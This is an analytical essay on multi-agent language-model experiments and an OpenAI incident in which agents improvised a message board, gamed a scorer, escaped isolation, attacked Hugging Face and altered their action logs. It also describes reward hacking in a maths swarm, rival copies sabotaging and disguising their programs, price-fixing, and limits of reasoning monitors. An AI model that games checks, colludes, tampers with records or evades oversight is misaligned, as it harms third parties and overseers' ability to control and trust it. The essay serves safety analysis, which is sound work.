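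There is fairly good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps catch reward hacking. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR designed an automated monitor to look for reward hacking in o3's reasoning on 2,752 past queries. METR's staff then read the highest-scoring passages and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking, though much of it was in clipped, incomplete sentences. METR (2025) later reported that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always showed that the model had used it, and that monitors were more reliable when the reasoning was more complex. This is encouraging here, because a strategy with many steps should be easier to spot than a quick shortcut.

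Reading a model's reasoning can also show that its good behaviour was accidental. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid games, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well for not avoiding a tile that could shut it down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Monitoring written reasoning also has clear limits. Among models that showed their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the runs with an exploit, so a monitor reading only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. When models gave a rationale, they often described the exploit as a sensible way to save time, so a monitor that looks for admissions of cheating will miss some of those runs too. Written reasoning can also leave out what actually led to an answer.

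Developers can make this worse if they penalise a model each time a monitor catches it planning to cheat, because the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. METR was therefore partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and it approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that seeing far fewer problems in a future model could be grounds for more concern, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

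Agents that train together in English could, without intending to hide anything, give an ordinary phrase a second meaning, much as the Hanabi agents did with their hints. A monitor that reads one message at a time would miss this. To discover it, the developer would have to compare what the agents write with what they do next, over many exchanges.

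## Testing the claim on groups of language models

If the pattern transfers, groups of language-model agents that adapt to one another should come up with strategies nobody had listed. Researchers have run enough such groups to check, though few did so to answer this question. For each experiment, it matters whether anything rewarded the agents, whether their weights changed or only their input, and whether somebody could have listed the outcome beforehand. It also matters whether the researchers tried a single agent on the same problem, because otherwise we can't tell what the group contributed.

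### Training models together

The experiment most like hide-and-seek also uses RL and opponents that learn, but its players are language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on social dilemmas, games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if they all do.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The pair played the game repeatedly. Because the prisoner's dilemma appears often in language models' training data, the researchers removed its name and called the actions A and B.

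They also designed Trust-and-Split, a game with messages in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then asks for a number of coins, and a formula divides the coins. The pair does best by telling the truth and giving every coin to the winning hand, which earns them 10 × 10 = 100 in total. If both ask for everything and get half each, they earn only 5 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 55.

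Piche and colleagues used self-play to train open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and all of them became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' scores started above the greedy level and drifted down. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

These agents learned through reinforcement learning while their opponents were learning too, as in hide-and-seek. But people had described this outcome long before. Small networks learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma in 1996, and Piche and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would do the same. Their new finding was that cooperative habits learned from human text did not last once selfishness earned more reward.

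In a further test, the researchers trained a small Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, an OpenAI model whose weights they could not change. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to take more than its share, sometimes by misstating whose hand had won. The researchers ran this test only once because of the cost. The self-play agents had not learned to lie, presumably because a partner that always asks for everything can't be misled. GPT-5 nano acted on what it was told, so the Qwen model could gain by lying to it. The lying therefore came from one side adapting to a fixed opponent, as in the attacks on frozen Go programs.

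The researchers then tried to prevent the greed with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary RL strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which the result beat the average. Let A_t be the agent's advantage in round t and B_t its partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces A_t with

A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …),

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives older rounds less weight. Setting both to 1 shows the idea. Suppose that sharing costs the agent 1 and gains its partner 2. If the agent's advantages so far add up to +3, sharing scores −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training encourages it. If they add up to −3, sharing scores −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to stop when they haven't.

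In the prisoner's dilemma, this led to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs ended in cooperation. New RL agents that trained against those six also learned to cooperate, since greed no longer increased their reward. Agents trained instead on the pair's total reward cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them. What an agent learned therefore depended heavily on its counterpart, as the mechanism predicts, although game theorists had already named every resulting behaviour.

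### Improving the instructions instead of the weights

Developers can also optimise a group by rewriting its prompts. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested 18 models in a game about costly help. Each of two agents must choose among options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying 0.10 and giving up the chance to answer an easy question of its own. It can then post a warning. The score for a game is

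0.35L + 0.15F + 0.50T − 0.10Q.

L is the share of agents that answered their own question, F the share that made the correct final choice, and Q the share that gave up points to look. T is 1 if every agent chose correctly and 0 otherwise. If both agents look, warn each other and choose correctly, they score 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If both only answer their own question and then choose incorrectly, they score 0.35.

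Malenfant let a program improve the prompts. Between rounds, the model reviewed its past games and scores and proposed new instructions, while its weights stayed fixed. With Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of agents that paid to look fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on this. A pair that avoids that option without looking can score up to 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, far more than honest teamwork earns. When Malenfant kept the prompts but removed the link between value and danger, team success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, it fell to zero.

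A developer who measured only team success would have seen perfect results, even though the agents had stopped checking anything for each other. The result is a useful warning but weak evidence for transfer of pattern. Malenfant had built the regularity into the game and prepared the altered versions to detect its use. A lone agent facing the same choices could also have learned the shortcut, because it doesn't depend on a partner that adapts.

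Malenfant's remedy removes the shortcut during optimisation by using pairs of games that look identical but hide different unsafe options, so a guess based on visible values must fail in one of them. Across five models with three runs each, the resulting agents kept looking and warning in all three versions of the game, though the smaller open models often failed to use the warnings.

Another of Malenfant's tests addresses the question raised earlier of whether anything pushes a fixed model towards a higher reward. The partner followed a script, and the prompt told the agent what share α of the team reward it would receive. If looking carries a penalty of k, it raises the agent's reward only when α > 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was just below that threshold and always looked when it was just above, with 405 decisions in each case. Claude Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the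 decisions where looking lost it points, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. So an instruction alone can make some models follow a reward closely, while others protect a partner even when doing so lowers their own reward.

### Rivals with fixed weights

The closest match to the measures and countermeasures of hide-and-seek comes from a test that involved no training. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to move the server side of the same program into a new programming language, and gave each copy a different language. No copy knew at first that the others existed. They worked for four hours, each on its own machine with access to the one that held the program. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

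The copies soon took one another for saboteurs. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' programs, and they disabled their rivals' accounts. Because such scripts find programs by name, Claude Opus 4.8 planned to give its script a random, harmless-looking name each time. Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its Rust program as a TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's script would not stop it.

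Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to test which language ran fastest and let the winner keep the program. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers abandoned what their users had asked for.

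The disguises clearly depended on rivals that responded, since an agent working alone has no reason to disguise its program. The lack of a single-agent comparison therefore matters less here than elsewhere. The agents also adapted within a few hours, without any change to their weights. But anyone who has read about computer break-ins could have listed locked accounts and disguised programs in advance. The speed contest is a better candidate for a strategy nobody had listed, because each agent's orders ruled out losing it. But people also settle arguments by contest, and Anthropic published no list of expected outcomes to compare this one with.

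In a second test, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Such sellers would normally undercut one another until the price was close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Price-fixing is an old offence that most people would think to check for. Price matching without communication is more worrying for someone who monitors messages, because there is no agreement to read.

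### Agreement in larger groups

Agents can also develop shared habits without any conflict. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game run on four models. A program repeatedly pairs agents at random, and each agent picks a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt shows its last five games and its points, but does not mention that it belongs to a larger group. The models' weights stay fixed.

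Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter with every model, and groups of 200 did too, as expected from earlier work with people and simple simulations. Groups also favoured certain letters even when single agents did not, which Ashery and colleagues had less reason to expect. With the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, but the groups leaned towards M.

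The preference for M appeared in an agent's third game. An agent that had failed to match twice, playing M against Q and then Q against M, next chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, so that it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage, which grew as more agents met partners who had already succeeded with M.

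Ashery and colleagues stress that the group's bias is hard to work out from isolated agents. This is true when a tester asks each agent once, with an empty memory. However, the researchers explained the bias by giving one agent different histories and recording its replies, and another tester could do the same in advance. But the researchers needed the group to show which histories would matter. The experiment makes a good case for testing groups, although the outcome was still a letter from a list the researchers had supplied.

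Ashery and colleagues also let a group agree on one letter and then added agents that always chose the other. For one combination of model and letter, these agents were enough to change the convention when they made up 2% of the group, or about one agent in 48, while another combination required 67%.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed even the points and the memory. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. The program picks an agent, shows it what all the others currently support, and asks it to choose again. If N₊ agents support one option and N₋ the other, the lead is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N, and for nearly all of the ten models the chance of choosing the first option was close to

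P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. With β = 3.5, it does so about 80% of the time, so the majority grows.

Whether the whole group agrees also depends on its size. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of N agents can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as groups grew, so each of these models had a maximum group size for reaching full agreement in a reasonable time.

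| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

These models are now old, and the GPT-4 Turbo result at 1,000 agents comes from one simulation. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) instead attributes the limit to perception. The models recognise a large majority in a list of any length, but find a slight one harder to detect as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had found little difference between models in simple counting tasks, so miscounting is probably not the whole explanation.

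After the study appeared in *Science Advances*, De Marzo told ScienceAlert that it showed "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents could already work together on complex tasks. That caution seems right, and the result means even less for the question of surprises because the agents had nothing to gain and remembered nothing. The formula describes how one agent answers one prompt, and the group's behaviour follows from applying it repeatedly.

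Agreement among agents is also a poor sign that they are right. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. Even where the people had participated as actively as the agents, the agent groups reached full agreement more often, by 34 or 44 percentage points depending on whether the model reasoned before replying. When Shao altered the puzzle so that a memorised answer no longer helped, the groups whose agents reasoned before replying agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

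Agents can act alike without influencing each other, because copies of a model in the same situation tend to do the same thing. Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time on a programming project, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents sharing a limited system each checked it about 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This behavior is a serious problem for whoever runs the system, but neither result meets the condition that a surprise must come from mutual adaptation.

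### Comparing a group with one agent

Some studies omit the single-agent comparison deliberately. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, wanted to measure whether a group is more than a collection of individuals, and explicitly did not try to show that it beats one agent. In the experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55 and all ten guess 5, the total is 50. If they all then switch to 6, it is 60. They can alternate between these totals forever unless some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

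Riedl's main measure asks how well the group's present state predicts its next one, beyond what the individual members predict:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).

V_t is the group's error in round t, X_{k,t} is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means the group's error contains information about its future beyond the sum of the members' separate contributions. To see what chance would produce, Riedl shuffled the data, either mixing up which agent made which guess or shifting the agents' guesses in time relative to one another.

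Across 600 groups, the pooled results were well above chance. The agents developed steadier and more complementary roles when the prompt gave them personalities and told them to think about what the others might do. But the share of groups that solved the task did not differ significantly between prompts. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 5% significance test on their own on the main measure, no more than expected by chance. The pooled tests can still detect a small effect spread over many groups, and Riedl found similar signs with several other models. The method may help a developer tell whether agents are coordinating at all, but it can't show that they have found a strategy nobody listed. The game also gave the agents no reward beyond the hint of "too high" or "too low."

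When researchers also tested a single agent, the comparison could change the conclusion. Anthropic gave four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could do the reasoning. When groups chose wrongly, they had failed to combine what their members knew. Groups of people fail at the same exercise in the same way.

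A comparison can also mislead when the two sides have different tasks. In a search for software vulnerabilities, 45 cooperating copies of Mythos Preview found 266 while processing 27 million tokens, and separate copies found 21 while processing 6.5 million. But the separate copies had instructions to look only in the core of each program, and about half of the vulnerabilities the group found were outside it. Within the core, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the group did search differently, partly because its members built tools and specialised.

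In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues make the much broader claim that failures such as collusion cannot be reduced to individual agents. They studied agents that compete for shared resources or pass work along a chain. The naming game is a reason to be careful with the words "cannot be reduced", because a bias that one test of a single agent misses may show up in a better test. The claim requires ruling out that possibility.

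### A cheat spreads through a mathematics swarm

The most detailed case of agents influencing one another began as a study of collaboration. Six researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, and published the results in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each agent had its own mathematical persona and workspace. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grading software accepted.

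The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit, but only the grader enforced the rule. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture locked that conjecture, so no other agent could earn credit for it.

The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. One agent, called prover-theta, then had trouble submitting an answer because the grader cut off expressions with nested brackets. While working around this, it noticed that the grader blocked only four Lean commands, and that an agent could still redefine the symbols in a conjecture. This is like proving that 2 + 2 = 5 by declaring that "5" means four. The statement's text stayed the same, so the grader accepted the proof. Prover-theta saved the method in its notes for future runs.

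The trick then spread through the library. Agents looking for good proof techniques found the false proofs there, figured out how they worked and copied the method into their own notes. By 12:43, the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Nine per cent of the agents cheated without hesitation, and another 5% cheated after first refusing. One of these reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", since others had cheated without being punished. Another saw that the problems were running out and decided to cheat faster. Sixty-two per cent never noticed and kept trying to write proofs until no problems were left.

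The remaining 24% objected without being asked. Prover-beta audited the library and warned three other agents by direct message that the proofs were fake. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report before leaving the simulation. The Indian Express reports that agents also organised boycotts and proposed repairs to the grader. Their formal complaints went to an address that nobody checked until the run was over.

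Prover-theta found the flaw while stuck on its own submission, and a lone agent could have done the same. A swarm of 100 simply gets more chances. If each agent had a 1% chance of finding the trick by itself, the probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Neither news report mentions a run with a single agent, so we can't tell whether the other agents made Prover-theta any more likely to find the flaw. The cheat was also ordinary reward hacking, so it was hardly unexpected.

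The spread of the cheating is different, because agents that had refused to cheat changed their minds in response to what others did. The rule that locked each problem also put honest agents at a greater disadvantage as the cheating went on. The agents adapted to one another through shared files, without any change to their weights. The opposition was also a response to the cheats, and according to The Next Web, the researchers had not designed for it. It is the best candidate in this experiment for a behavior nobody had listed, although people who discover fraud at work also warn colleagues, complain and boycott.

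The exchange was short. Cheating prompted auditing, but neither report describes cheats learning to evade the auditors, and after 12:43 there was nothing left to win. At least one agent also wrote that the problems were there to test its alignment, so some of the good behaviour may have depended on suspecting a test. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes it less likely to be a fluke, but doesn't give the number of runs.

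The DeepMind researchers argue that fixing the grader would not be enough, because agents would look for new flaws faster than people could repair them. They recommend giving swarms open, monitored channels, penalties that rise with repeated offences, and a way for agents to help make the rules. They also argue that agents without proper channels will build hidden ones, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. Their run supports part of this, since the objectors discovered the fraud in the same library that had spread it. It gives less support to the proposed penalties and rules, which the researchers apparently did not test.

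### Which results resemble the games

| Experiment | What the agents were working for | What changed | Could somebody have listed the outcome? | Comparison with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | Reward in training | Weights | Yes, greed was the prediction | One learner against a fixed model also became greedy |
| Costly warnings | A score used to rewrite prompts | Prompts | Yes, the designer built in the shortcut | No solo run of the rewritten prompts |
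| Conflicting programming jobs | The assigned task | Context and files | Mostly, except perhaps the speed contest | None reported |
| Naming game | Points shown in the prompt | Memory of five games | Agreement yes, the bias less easily | Yes, with empty and with supplied memories |
| Two meaningless options | Nothing | The others' choices | Largely | One agent's response explains the group |
| Number guessing | Matching a target | Context | No new strategy to list | None, by design |
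| Mathematics swarm | Credit for proofs | Notes and shared library | The cheat yes, the organised opposition less easily | None reported |

The conflict over programming languages most resembles the games, because each side's defence gave the other a reason to find a new attack. The mathematics swarm partly resembles them, but it stops after one move and one reply. Trust-and-Split uses the same kind of learning as hide-and-seek, and it reproduced a failure already seen in small networks. That result is not a surprise, but it is useful to developers as evidence that a known failure can carry over from older agents to language models.

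Several other results look more like the behaviour of human groups, in which sellers fix prices, committees ignore what only one member knows, and employees report fraud. Testers can therefore draw practical predictions from the literature on how organisations fail, although the resemblance has limits, as Shao's overly agreeable groups show. The experiments with meaningless options and number guessing provide little evidence for or against inventive strategies, because the agents had almost no room to invent any.

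None of these experiments produced a clear equivalent of box surfing, but none gave it much chance to appear. The programming conflict lasted four hours and the cheating in the mathematics swarm less than thirty minutes, while box surfing appeared only after a very long quiet period. Piche and colleagues did train their agents against changing opponents, but in games where a player can do little more than send a message and name a number. A fairer test would give language-model agents a rich environment, opponents that keep what they learn, and a long run. Before it began, the researchers would write down the strategies they expected.

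## Judging the July 2026 Hugging Face incident as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents a rich environment and several days to run, which the experiments had lacked. It also accidentally left them a way to communicate with each other, which they used to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because the incident was not a planned experiment, there is no list of expected strategies and no comparison group of agents that could not communicate.

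Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) examines the company's own agents and their training. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR warns that its AI readers may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

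### Four days on a message board

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without access to the internet. But many of the tasks (30–40%, according to the test's creators) were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness could not lead to the string.

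On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that the other agents also used. Others found the request and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so the strings alone would have earned full marks.

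The agents divided up this work. One of them took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work derived from that agent's assignments.

Some agents also risked failing their own task to help others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer handles that answer. Several agents therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they stopped running, even though a malfunction could have spoiled their own result. Other agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments.

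The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the scorer, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. They got past their isolation, entered Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data. They also interfered with the records of their own actions. METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests.

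A few agents left after writing that the attack was unethical. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an undated online explainer, quotes three agents asking themselves whether to warn a human and reports that METR found no sign that any of them tried. In Google DeepMind's mathematics swarm, by contrast, the agents that objected sent formal complaints.

### What had already happened in training

OpenAI describes the models' earlier history in its technical report and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For some training samples, OpenAI enables features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then message each other. It intends most other agents in training to stay isolated. In May and June, it ran reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release, including the one that later drove the attack. Many of the training environments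 had neither messaging nor internet access.

On 12 May, an agent in one of these runs needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. From the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, forming a first message board. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that in one such case OpenAI had forgotten to upload a file.

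An internal team noticed an agent using the board in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not realise how much it mattered. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought down the service that held the board. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service over the next two days, which happened to erase the messages. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level during the run, but the more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Agents had also increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses. When such behaviour helped an agent complete its task, the agent earned reward, and training strengthened the behaviour.

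This history makes the incident more like the games than it first appears. OpenAI meant to train many agents separately, but once the agents could read each other's notes, it was in effect doing some cooperative multi-agent RL, partly as self-play. However, OpenAI says such improvised channels were rare in training.

### Four explanations for the cooperation

In the MIT Technology Review article *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Huckins (2026) wrote that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. This could have happened because the models carried over habits from their authorised work with subagents, or because training rewarded them for cheating together. They could also have learned teamwork from human writing, or cooperated because they were nearly identical copies with the same aim.

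OpenAI favours the subagent explanation for how the communication began. If it is right, agents should improvise channels before anything has rewarded them for doing so, and should organise themselves like a manager and its subagents. Some agents on the board did hand out assignments, and others accepted them surprisingly readily. In one exchange, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems, but after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it carried on as if it now had permission. A model trained to take orders from other agents might well do this. But an authorised subagent works on part of its manager's task, whereas the agents on the board had many different tasks and no authority over each other.

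If reward for shared cheating was the main cause, communication should have increased during training, especially the kinds that helped agents earn reward. The rise in serious cases fits this well. The overall rate stayed level, which fits less well unless most of the notes earned nothing. Reward also can't explain the first note, because nothing had yet reinforced that behaviour. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, made a similar point to MIT Technology Review when he said that people who commit fraud don't need to have done it before to see that it could work.

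The third explanation predicts that a language model would leave notes and share out work even without multi-agent training, because people do. The agents did use familiar human conventions, but this is weak evidence about what led them to cooperate, since a model that has learned from human writing will probably cooperate in human ways whatever the cause. The agents announced holds and vetoes, and two of them independently thought of personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Gizmodo compared the agents' behaviour to that of people swept up in a mob.

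If the agents cooperated because they were near-identical copies, they should have understood each other easily and worked less well with unrelated models. METR noticed that agents often made sense of messages that seemed far too short to understand, and suggested that running on the same or similar models gave them a shared context. Agents with exactly the same task also formed teams.

It is less clear that the agents had one objective. Each had its own score, and they shared an obstacle, the scorer. Some agents that took risks believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed leaving something behind to report on the scorer removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the small benefit didn't justify the risk to its task. Others went ahead while noting that they would gain nothing. The group therefore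 included both agents that put their own score first and agents that accepted some disadvantage to help.

A developer could distinguish between the explanations by repeating a harmless version of the test in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised work with subagents | Train a comparable model without the collaboration features | Fewer agents start a channel, even early in training |
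| Reward for shared cheating | Withhold reward from training runs that used an improvised channel | Channels still appear at first, but serious sharing does not increase |
| Human teamwork in text | Test the model before it has had any RL | Agents already leave notes and divide up work |
| Near-identical copies with one aim | Mix unrelated models, or let only one agent in each group succeed | Agents answer fewer requests and take fewer risks for each other |

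METR found that the internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. To tell which model was more likely to join, we would also need to know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. OpenAI already has those numbers and each model's training history, so it could also check whether the model with more exposure to improvised channels in training joined at a higher rate.

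The causes probably worked together. Subagent training may have made the first notes more likely, and reward then strengthened the kinds of sharing that earned it. Running on similar models would have made it easy for agents to understand each other. Of the four causes, reward has the best evidence, because OpenAI saw serious sharing rise during training, although the rise alone doesn't prove that reward caused it. OpenAI presents the subagent explanation as a belief. Old records can show that subagent training came first, but not what would have happened without it.

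### The scorer never fought back

In hide-and-seek, each side's defence defeated the other side's strategy and gave that side a reason to look for a new one. The ExploitGym agents had no such arms race with the scorer they were trying to beat. They were all on the same side, the scorer did not change, and the check that worried them most did not exist.

The agents did adapt to one another as partners. They introduced mailboxes when the board became cluttered and signatures when names became unreliable, and later agents built on what earlier ones had found. They adapted through messages and files during the test, so what one agent learned could outlast its run.

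Some of the agents' strategies also needed a group. An agent that stops running when it submits an answer cannot learn how the scorer treats that answer, but it can submit so that other agents learn the result. This partly makes up for the lack of a single-agent comparison. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, would probably not have managed several of the group's other achievements, though METR did not test this.

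The group was not necessarily more successful, however. By 13 July, it had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. The board may have lowered some scores, because agents read warnings there that the strings they had worked out would not be enough, when a lone agent that just submitted its string would have passed.

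Testers could probably have listed only some of these strategies beforehand. Any careful tester in 2026 would have expected agents to cheat and to search for answers online, and researchers had already warned about agents communicating in secret. But a list of likely failures for a test of isolated agents would hardly have included agents that risked their own task to show others how the scorer worked, or agents that sought recruits with the least to lose. People make such sacrifices for a group, so the idea itself is not new. No one wrote a list in advance, so this is a judgement. Still, the incident is better evidence that groups of language-model agents can produce unlisted collective strategies than that they will produce the long series of measures and countermeasures seen in hide-and-seek.

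The closest thing to a countermeasure was that agents began communicating again after OpenAI had cut off their communication. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some were communicating again by 17:00 the next day, about 20 hours later. They used a feature that OpenAI's fix had left open, much as the seekers in hide-and-seek used ramps that the hiders had locked. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three successive communities of agents, the last of which took over part of OpenAI's systems.

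The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI cleared the message board only as a side effect of repairing a security flaw. The July agents had no record of the old messages, but OpenAI notes that the research model behind them had trained while the first board existed, so the habit may have survived in its weights after the messages were deleted.

Hugging Face's defenders were another adaptive counterpart, and there was some real back-and-forth with them, but it lasted only days. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the company traced 17,600 actions over four and a half days and found that the attacker changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. METR reports that when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the others that its route was dead.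 Most of the agents that had coordinated the attack had already stopped running by then.

The incident also gave far more warning than box surfing did. A tester watching hide-and-seek would have had to wait through a long period in which nothing new appeared. At OpenAI, staff noticed signs twice in the 60 days between the first note on 12 May and the main attack on 11 July. One team noticed the board in May. Staff also investigated an alert on 27 June and linked it to agents using a shared service as a message board, but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI needed to recognise the significance of what its staff had already seen.

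### From a test to deployment

A sceptic can point out that the incident did not happen in deployment. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and that the agents were working on a hacking test it had set them. *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, adds that publicly available models would almost certainly refuse to carry out such attacks.

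This is a good reason not to use the incident to estimate how often products will attack other companies, but a weaker reason to dismiss the communication, which began in May on tasks unrelated to hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a public model, although it took part without its usual cybersecurity filters.

The sceptic is right that flawed tasks contributed a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up about

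(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the others. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and some had far more than its products allow.

But broken tasks are also common outside tests. For example, users forget to attach files, and passwords expire. OpenAI writes that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Most deployed agents will probably stop or ask for help long before they start looking for other agents, but a company that runs thousands of them for days cannot assume that every one will.

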